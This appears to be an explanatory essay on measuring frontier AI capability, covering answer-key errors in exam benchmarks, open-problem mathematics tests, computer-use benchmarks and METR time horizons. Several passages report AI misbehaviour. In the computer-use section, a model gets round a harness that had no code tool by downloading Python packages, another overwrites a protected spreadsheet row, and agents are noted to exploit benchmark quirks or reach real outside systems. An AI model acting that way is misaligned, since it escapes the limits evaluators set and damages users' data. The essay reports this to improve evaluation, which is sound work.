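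FutureHouse used its own search agent alongside independent specialists, and a paper that contradicts an answer may itself be mistaken. The exam's organizers, Phan and colleagues, found less disagreement when they had experts check the answer key. The rate was 15.4% overall, and 18% or 25% on a health-focused subset, depending on how they counted. Even the lowest of these figures matters a great deal for a claim about Nobel winners. If 15% of the answers are wrong, a chemist who knows everything scores about 85%, and a system that scores 95% must be reproducing many of the mistakes in the key.

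For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs may concern the worked solution, since 10 of the team's 19 categories of fault do, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the exam had bad answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam, close to FutureHouse's figure.

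However, the gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious answers and suggest fixes. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models' suggestions may still have moved the answer key toward the answers models tend to give.

FrontierMath had serious errors too, although mathematicians wrote the problems and had time to check them. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the 50 hardest problems, or 38%, so errors were common in the hardest tier too.

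Correcting FrontierMath's errors raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore mattered little for choosing between two models. But Anthropic's claim is about reaching a level, and errors in the answer key can move a system from one side of that level to the other. Evaluators should have two experts who didn't write a question solve it without seeing the key, and publish the share of questions on which the experts disagree with the key.

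### Problems that nobody has solved

Closed questions can show only a limited amount, even with a perfect answer key, because somebody already knew every answer, usually a competent specialist without a Nobel Prize. If laureates and ordinary professors both score 85% on an exam, a system with the same score might match either group. Phan and colleagues themselves warn that a high score on HLE alone would not show that a system can do research independently.

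Amodei's essays mention proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, and mathematicians can now test for that under controlled conditions. Companies had announced several AI solutions to open problems by mid-2026, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains why such announcements are hard to interpret. Companies announce successes but not failures, so the public can't calculate a success rate. They often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems adds that outsiders often can't tell how hard people had already tried to solve a problem.

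Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, he picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The result is a list of 68 conjectures, and a system must prove or disprove each one. Three of them come from a famous puzzle about the smallest number of colors needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so each number has its own entry.

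Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access and no human help, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so grading requires no answer key or human referee.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218, showing that a kind of infinite network cannot exist, although Erdős and two colleagues had suspected it did. It proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. It also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but this cost $405 and didn't count toward the score because it was over budget. The run could exceed the budget because OpenAI had not yet published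 Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the benchmark score apart from further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
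|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none, which is too small a difference to show that Astra is better. With 2 out of 68, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that solves none could still have a true rate of 5%. The repeated attempts are more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, so its success on them was not luck, while each of the other four models tried each problem only once and failed both.

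The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the prose version could cite.

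By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month solved many of them at once. Because Bloom had fixed his list in August, outsiders could see that three quarters of it remained unsolved, but they could not calculate a success rate for OpenAI's model because they did not know which of the problems it had tried or what the attempts had cost.

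Nobody has given a Nobel-level mathematician the same 68 problems at 72 hours each, so there is no direct human comparison for Astra's 3%. Most of the problems have resisted specialists for decades, and an outstanding mathematician would very likely solve none in that time. Solving one is therefore strong evidence of ability, but evaluators should not treat Astra's 66 failures as proof that it falls short of Anthropic's bar, because failure on problems this hard is only weak evidence that a system lacks ability.

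The First Proof project avoids part of this difficulty. Its problems come from mathematicians' current research, and the contributors had already solved them but not published the solutions, so every problem is known to be solvable. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems, and at least one system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Unlike Lean, the referees could judge novelty and exposition as well as correctness, but people have to repeat the grading for every new system.

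### Choosing what to work on

In all these tests, a person chose the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that people celebrated Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. A system that solved all 68 problems would be extremely useful but might still be unable to write a list like Bloom's.

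Some newer tests are closer to scientific work, but this gap remains. OpenAI had 173 scientists write the tasks for its LifeSciBench, which requires models to interpret evidence from tables, figures and sequence files and draw conclusions that would help an expert reviewer. The average task takes four steps. The scientists still decided which questions were worth asking and supplied the material for answering them.

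Evaluators could directly test how well the system chooses problems. They could give it and ten established researchers the same recent papers and unpublished data, and ask each for three research questions with a plan for answering them. Specialists would rank the proposals without knowing which came from the system, and laboratories would carry out the best ones, regardless of who wrote them. The ranking would take weeks and the experiments could take years, but the ranking alone would be weaker evidence because good scientists often disagree about which proposals will work out.

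Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a new result within hours. In chemistry or medicine, somebody has to run an experiment, so evidence of new results will arrive more slowly. Nobel-level ability on the strict reading will therefore be harder to establish in most disciplines than in mathematics.

### Sampling "most disciplines"

A single total score cannot show whether a system has mastered most disciplines. On an exam with 600 questions in mathematics and 100 each in biology, law, engineering and history, a system that got 95% in mathematics and 45% in every other subject would score 75% overall. With a pass mark of 70%, it would pass the exam while failing four of the five disciplines. HLE's total has a similar weakness, because contributors declared the subject of their own questions and the balance of subjects depends partly on who chose to contribute.

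A better test starts with a list of disciplines that the evaluators publish before they see any results. They could use an existing list, such as the fields under which a national statistics office counts doctorates. Within each discipline, they would list the main subfields, draw topics from them at random, and commission new questions on those topics from several writers. Without random selection, the physics section might cover only the writers' own interests, such as string theory. Specialists in each discipline would take the same exam to provide its human baseline.

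Each discipline then needs enough questions. Suppose a system gets 40 out of 50 in chemistry:

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.11$$

With 50 questions, the interval runs from 69% to 91%. If good chemists average 75% and the very best average 88%, both averages fall within it, so evaluators cannot tell which group the system resembles. Narrowing the margin of error to ±5 points takes about 250 questions, and ±3 points takes nearly 700. Testing 30 disciplines with 250 questions each would require 7,500 questions, three times as many as HLE has.

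Small samples are less of a problem for judging whether a system has mastered most disciplines than for judging whether it has mastered any one of them. Suppose the pass mark is 40 out of 50 and a system's true level is 75% in all 30 disciplines, just below the mark. It has about a 26% chance of passing each discipline by luck, so it would pass about 8, well short of the 16 it needs for a majority. Evaluators could therefore be fairly sure that the system had not mastered most disciplines, even if they were quite unsure about a single one, such as chemistry. This works only if the luck in different disciplines is independent. Lenient grading or a common fault in the answer keys could push the system over the mark in many disciplines at once.

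The evaluators should report each discipline separately, with the system's score and its interval, the specialists' score, and the error rate of the answer key. Some disciplines will have no scores at first. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can agree on what is correct, and treated questions from more subjective fields as uncertain. A literary scholar's best work can rarely be checked against an answer key, so specialists in such fields would have to compare essays by the system and by leading scholars without knowing who wrote which. Until they do, those fields should stay on the list as untested, because removing them would lower the number of disciplines the system needs for a majority.

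## Operating a computer as a person does

The second ability on Anthropic's list is to navigate every interface available to a person doing digital work. A system has this ability if it can see the screen as an image, hear calls and recordings, and act by moving a mouse, typing and using a web browser.

Software can also operate other software through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program send written commands to another. To book a meeting, an office worker opens the calendar, clicks on an empty slot on Thursday and types a title. An AI system using an API can book the same meeting by sending the calendar service a line of text with the date and title. Booking it this way does not show that the system could have used the calendar's buttons.

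Some harnesses offer a middle option, the *accessibility tree*, which is a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Blind office workers use the same information through screen readers, so a system that relies on it is still essentially using a human interface. But the system no longer has to find those items by sight, and many programs provide only an incomplete tree. Evaluators should therefore report whether the system had access to the tree.

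### One task from start to finish

OSWorld is a widely used benchmark for this component. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, or 361 for evaluators who leave out eight that depend on Google Drive, as XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page permits. In one task that Epoch AI describes, the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A run might go like this:

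1. The harness starts a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software. It runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and has a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint.
2. The harness sends the model the instruction and a picture of the screen.
3. The model replies with a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. To select the last slide it might write `pyautogui.click(130, 840)`, where the two numbers are a position on the screen.
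4. The harness runs the code and sends a new picture. The model holds Shift, clicks on the slide above, chooses "Duplicate Slide" from a menu and saves the file, looking at a fresh picture after each action.
5. The model declares that it has finished, and a script compares the state of the machine with the target state.

The script ignores the route. A system that opened the wrong menu three times still passes if it ends with the right slides.

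Good checking scripts are hard to write. In another OSWorld task, the system must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The script checks only that the zoom has decreased, so a system that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. In a third task, the system must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script requires noon for both days, but the instruction doesn't mention noon. Epoch judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks invalid because of serious errors.

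### What the original scores show

People solved about 72% of the tasks in XLANG Lab's original study. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without special access to code or the accessibility tree, and the top system of any kind at 90.2%, as of August 2026.

These results don't show that the systems beat a skilled office worker. The people in the study were college students, and some probably had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. The tasks are also short. The students' median time was two minutes, and most tasks need fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. If 10% of the tasks are still invalid, a flawless system would score around 90%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. XLANG Lab addressed more than 300 problems in the version it calls OSWorld-Verified, so scores from before and after those changes aren't directly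 comparable.

Part of the score reflects skill at writing scripts. One of Epoch's analysts went through every task, and a colleague checked a sample. They found that a system could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a *terminal*, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, scripts could replace much of the clicking. Even if Fable 5 solved all of that 45% by script, it must have solved at least about three quarters of the remaining tasks, which call for the graphical interface, to reach 86%. That is good evidence that it can use ordinary desktop programs for a few minutes at a time. A score of 50% would have been much weaker evidence, because scripts could have accounted for most of it.

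### Full and partial credit

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). One task is to file an expense claim. The system has to follow a PDF guide, fill in an old-fashioned web portal, find the correct amount among untidy receipts, trace the charges through email and a bank account, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the system is working. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the system has to ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

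Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of adding them up. *Full completion* is the share of tasks in which the system passes every checkpoint. The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task, with some checkpoints counting more than others. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the system passes checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 within each task. For $N$ tasks,

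$$\text{full} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} x_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Missing one checkpoint makes the product of a task's checkpoint scores zero but takes only a few points off the partial score. A system with a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, would average a partial score of 95% but fully complete a task with 27 checkpoints only about 25% of the time, because $0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$.

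The best system in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score, so it can't be compared with the 20.6%. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, but the two partial scores can't be compared fairly either, because the tests differed. The benchmark's builders tested Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks of the June release, while OpenAI tested Astra on the part of the August release that works without internet access and reported its best result at any effort setting.

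Journalists have also confused the two measures. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took a partial score of 73% for Sai, Simular's agent, to mean that it could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, reports that Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks.

Newer systems have roughly doubled the full-completion figure from June:

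| System | Reported by | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Sai | Steel.dev | 28.3% | 73.0% |
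| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given at launch | 72.6% |

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with results 13 points apart. The two results may come from different releases of the tasks, since Steel.dev warns that its own table mixes releases. Anthropic used the August tasks with further fixes to the setup and grading, some of which it had proposed. Anthropic's two models differ by about two tasks out of 108, too few to rank them.

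Astra's full completion rate is unknown. The other systems in the table with partial scores between 68% and 74% fully completed 28% to 39% of the tasks, so Astra's rate is probably near that range, unless the offline tasks are unusually easy or hard.

Whether 42% is low depends on what people would score. Two annotators completed each task, which shows that the tasks are possible. They also recorded how long a skilled user would need. As with FrontierMath, these times aren't a human baseline, so evaluators should ask experienced office workers to do the same tasks and grade the results with the same scripts.

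A low score on OSWorld 2.0 also doesn't show that a system is bad at using a mouse. The benchmark's builders found that the systems mostly handled single actions well but forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking and didn't check their work. Those are failures at long tasks, a separate component of Anthropic's package.

A few failures came from the interface itself. On a hotel-booking page, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen, and by the time the system clicks the close button, the button has moved. A person closes the pop-up without thinking. Of the tasks that should take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five AI models in the comparison, and 44% were hard. To judge how well a system handles the interface, evaluators should count failures like the missed close button separately from forgotten instructions.

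### A system that never touches the mouse

In one OSWorld task, a system must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above it. The system could do this by editing the file with a few lines of Python, without moving the mouse. It is unclear whether a system that did so would have the ability that Anthropic claimed.

An employer would probably say yes, because the spreadsheet is correct. Skilled people also write scripts, and the command line is one of the interfaces available to a person doing digital work. Failing the system for using a script would penalize it for choosing the faster method.

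However, Anthropic claimed that the system could navigate *all* interfaces, and this run involved only one. The script worked because Python can read spreadsheet files. The same system might be unable to use a government portal that has no API, or a program on a customer's computer that it can see only through screen sharing.

A script can also produce something subtly different from what the user wanted. In an OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the code underlying a workbook and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In a presentation task, it replaced an animated transition with a series of rendered pictures.

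The successful script is therefore evidence that the system can do the job, but not that it can or can't use the graphical interface. The interface should be marked "untested", the label OSWorld 2.0 also uses when a system takes a shortcut past the difficulty a task was meant to test. Such shortcuts are common. Across a combined 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface.

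Evaluators can settle this by running each task twice. In the open run, the system may use any route within its authorized scope. In the screen-only run, it gets pictures and sound and can act only by mouse and keyboard. Removing the code tool from the harness doesn't enforce this limit, because the system can still open a terminal with the mouse. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 download Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness included no tool for running code. Evaluators can more safely run the program used in the task on a second machine that has no terminal, and send the system only the picture and sound.

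A system that passes the open run but fails the screen-only run may be a very useful worker, but it doesn't meet the component as Anthropic worded it. A system that passes the screen-only run but fails the open run can use the interface but is poor at choosing a method. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (2025) reports on a variant of OSWorld that tests this choice by offering ready-made software tools alongside the screen.

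Other benchmarks let systems use either the screen or the terminal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than 1,000 professional tasks, allows both. Only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so a high total score would be weak evidence that a system can work through the screen.

### Covering "all interfaces"

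A system can do well on OSWorld 2.0 while being almost unable to handle some kinds of interaction. Only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing, and only 6 require the system to ask the user something. A system that failed all of these would lose at most 11 points. Even 5 successes out of 6 would be weak evidence of either ability, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 36% to nearly 100%.

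Evaluators should set a minimum number of tasks for each kind of interface and report each result separately. Thirty tasks are enough to tell a system that usually succeeds from one that often fails. An exact method, which also works for success rates near 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98% for 27 successes out of 30, and about 31% to 69% for 15 out of 30. Desktop programs and websites vary so much that evaluators need more tasks for them, perhaps 100 each.

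The original OSWorld runs only on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and Linux accounts for about 3% of the world's desktop web traffic. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that adds Windows, macOS, iPhones, Android phones, and jobs that start on one device and finish on another. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that AI agents performed significantly worse than people.

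Evaluators should test sound and video with separate tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, but in the published experiments the systems observed the computer through screenshots. The systems could cut a soundtrack with a script without hearing it. In one video task, they worked from still frames and missed the timing of the transitions. To test hearing, evaluators should ask questions that can be answered only from the sound, such as which of three people on a recorded call objected to the price.

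Live conversation is harder to simulate because real callers interrupt, mumble and change their minds. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 answers typed questions from a fixed set of facts. Evaluators could hire actors to make the same 30 calls to the system and to experienced receptionists.

Anthropic lists physical equipment as a separate property, but people often run such equipment from a screen, so it belongs in the coverage plan too. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine AI models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten kinds of household and industrial work. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes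 in a rack in 90 trials.

These failures are weak evidence about laboratory work, because a pipetting robot doesn't have to grasp a wet shirt. Control software also makes a large difference. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with improved ones.

*OSWorld 2.0* says that another benchmark, Orion, targets scientific software and laboratory automation, which makes it closer to Anthropic's claim. Evaluators who want a physical result could have the system pipette colored water into a well plate. Mistakes would cost almost nothing, and a technician could measure the color in each well.

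| Interface | Example of a task | Minimum tasks | Tests that cover part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Settle a delivery date across a long email thread | 30 | Email and team-chat tasks in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Audio | List what each speaker promised on a recorded call | 30 | Sound editing in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Video | Find the moment in a training film when a technician skips a step | 30 | Video editing in OSWorld 2.0 |
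| Desktop and phone programs | Move figures from a phone app into a formatted report | 100 | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0, OS-Omni |
| Browser | Change a booking on an unfamiliar website | 100 | OSWorld 2.0, OS-Omni |
| Live conversation | Take an order from a caller who changes it twice | 30 | Typed questions to the simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 |
| Remote equipment | Fill a plate with colored water in a given pattern | 30 | Orion, the humanoid robot test |

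The plan has 350 tasks, slightly fewer than the original OSWorld, though the calls and laboratory work would cost far more per task.

### Copies of websites or real ones

Evaluators also have to choose between real websites and copies for the browser tasks. About 10% of the original OSWorld tasks depend on live data. In one, the system has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on TripAdvisor, and the scoring script looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, every system fails the task, however good it is.

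OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by running its own versions of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. Every run starts from the same state, the benchmark can deliver an email mid-task, and no real money moves. But the copies lack some difficulties of the real web, such as sites that block suspected bots or change their layout overnight. The copies are also public, and the paper warns that agents may learn to exploit their quirks.

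BU Bench consists of 100 tasks on live websites. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, at a total cost of $580.87. The company ran the test with its own browser software, and an outsider who repeats it later will find that the websites have changed.

A mixture of copied and real sites would work best. Evaluators could run 70 of the 100 browser tasks on copies, which give a repeatable score, and 30 on real sites, with people attempting the same 30 in the same week. If a site breaks, the human scores will fall too, so evaluators will know not to blame the system. If the system matches people on the copies but falls well behind them on the real sites, the real sites should count for more, because those are what people use for digital work. Each live task should end before anything irreversible happens. The hotel-booking task in OSWorld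 2.0, for example, stops before the user enters personal information. AI agents under test reached real outside systems in 2026, so live tests also need containment, such as disposable accounts and a short list of sites the system can reach.

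## Long tasks and the time horizon

The third ability on Anthropic's list is autonomous work lasting "hours, days, or even weeks". Many failures in OSWorld 2.0, such as forgotten instructions and missed messages, were failures at this kind of work. The best-known measure of it is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long a system can keep running.

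### Three lengths of the same job

Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a payroll program that a skilled programmer would need 40 hours to write. The system finishes in six hours, but after two hours it stops to ask a manager about the overtime rules. The job's length is 40 hours in human working time and six hours in running time, and the system's longest stretch without human contact was four hours.

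Running time is a poor measure of how much work a system did, because it depends on the hardware and on how long the system waits for other programs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked on its own for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat app. The claim gives the running time and the time without human contact, but to place the job on METR's scale, evaluators would also need to know how long a skilled programmer would take to build the same app.

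Time without human contact is the easiest of the three to inflate, because a system can run for 48 hours without help while only repeating the same failed command.

Human working time is a better measure of the amount of work if the task is a single coherent piece. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

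Evaluators should therefore choose tasks by human working time and record the other two lengths for each run, because a manager who wants to leave a system alone for a week needs to know all three.

### How METR turns timed people into a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in a METR paper. The current procedure has five steps.

1. *Collect tasks.* METR uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.
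2. *Time skilled people.* METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the *geometric mean* of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
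3. *Run the system.* The system makes six separate attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
4. *Fit a curve.* METR finds the S-shaped *logistic curve* that best predicts the system's success from the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from eight hours to sixteen.
5. *Read off the horizons.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

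METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting procedure chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system. When $t = h$, the fraction is 1/2, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

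$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Some tasks are variants of each other, so METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

A system with a two-hour time horizon will complete some eight-hour tasks and fail some half-hour ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore misleading when it describes the result as based on the longest task a model can complete, although the same page gives the method correctly. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length.

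### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Greenblatt had expected almost exactly these values at the end of 2026 if METR's trend continued, so Mythos Preview reached them more than half a year early.

Suppose that the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. The two horizons then determine the slope:

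$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(16/3.1)} \approx 0.84$$

With this slope, the curve predicts success on about 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. It also puts the horizon at about half an hour for 95% success and four minutes for 99%. An employer might well care more about these two horizons than about the 16-hour one, but they are much less reliable.

One reason is that 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true value is 24 hours and the 80% horizon stays the same, the other two horizons change as well:

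| Success rate | Horizon if the 50% point is 16 hours | Horizon if the 50% point is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

In the second case, the system is better at long tasks and appears worse at short ones. It appears worse only because a single slope describes the whole curve, so anything that flattens one end also flattens the other.

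METR found the same problem from the other direction with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. As an experiment, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. A handful of odd failures or broken tasks can therefore determine where the curve puts the 95% and 99% points.

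Human time also predicts difficulty poorly in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose at all. If a 4-minute task and a 29-minute task are about equally hard for AI, it makes little sense to say that a system is 99% reliable on one and 95% reliable on the other. Fithian's result also implies that the early progress on the chart, from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, was much easier than the later progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

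METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and people's times on very short tasks are hard to measure reliably. Evaluators who need to know whether a system succeeds 99% of the time on half-hour jobs should give it several hundred half-hour jobs. They would need to measure separately whether it succeeds every time on the *same* job.

### Too few long tasks

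To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails, but it has few of the second kind. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the suite used for Mythos Preview, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

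The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 hours, about one working day, to 55 hours, well over a working week. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similarly wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

The interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning optimization tasks that the model was exceptionally good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. The horizon probably dropped so much because a handful of tasks can move the result by hours.

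The human times are also uncertain, and the interval doesn't account for this. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. A task that METR estimates at 20 hours could easily take anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high, for the same reason that the highest scorer on a noisy exam was probably a bit lucky. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that it is very unsure of the size of the correction.

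Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, so if four out of five people fail a task, its length is based only on the fifth person's time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, which could put Mythos Preview's at 7 hours or 37 hours.

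The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon's level. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, since an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. METR's estimates depend more on the period, with a doubling every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. But even if the trend is robust, uncertainty about the horizon's level makes it uncertain when models will reach any particular level.

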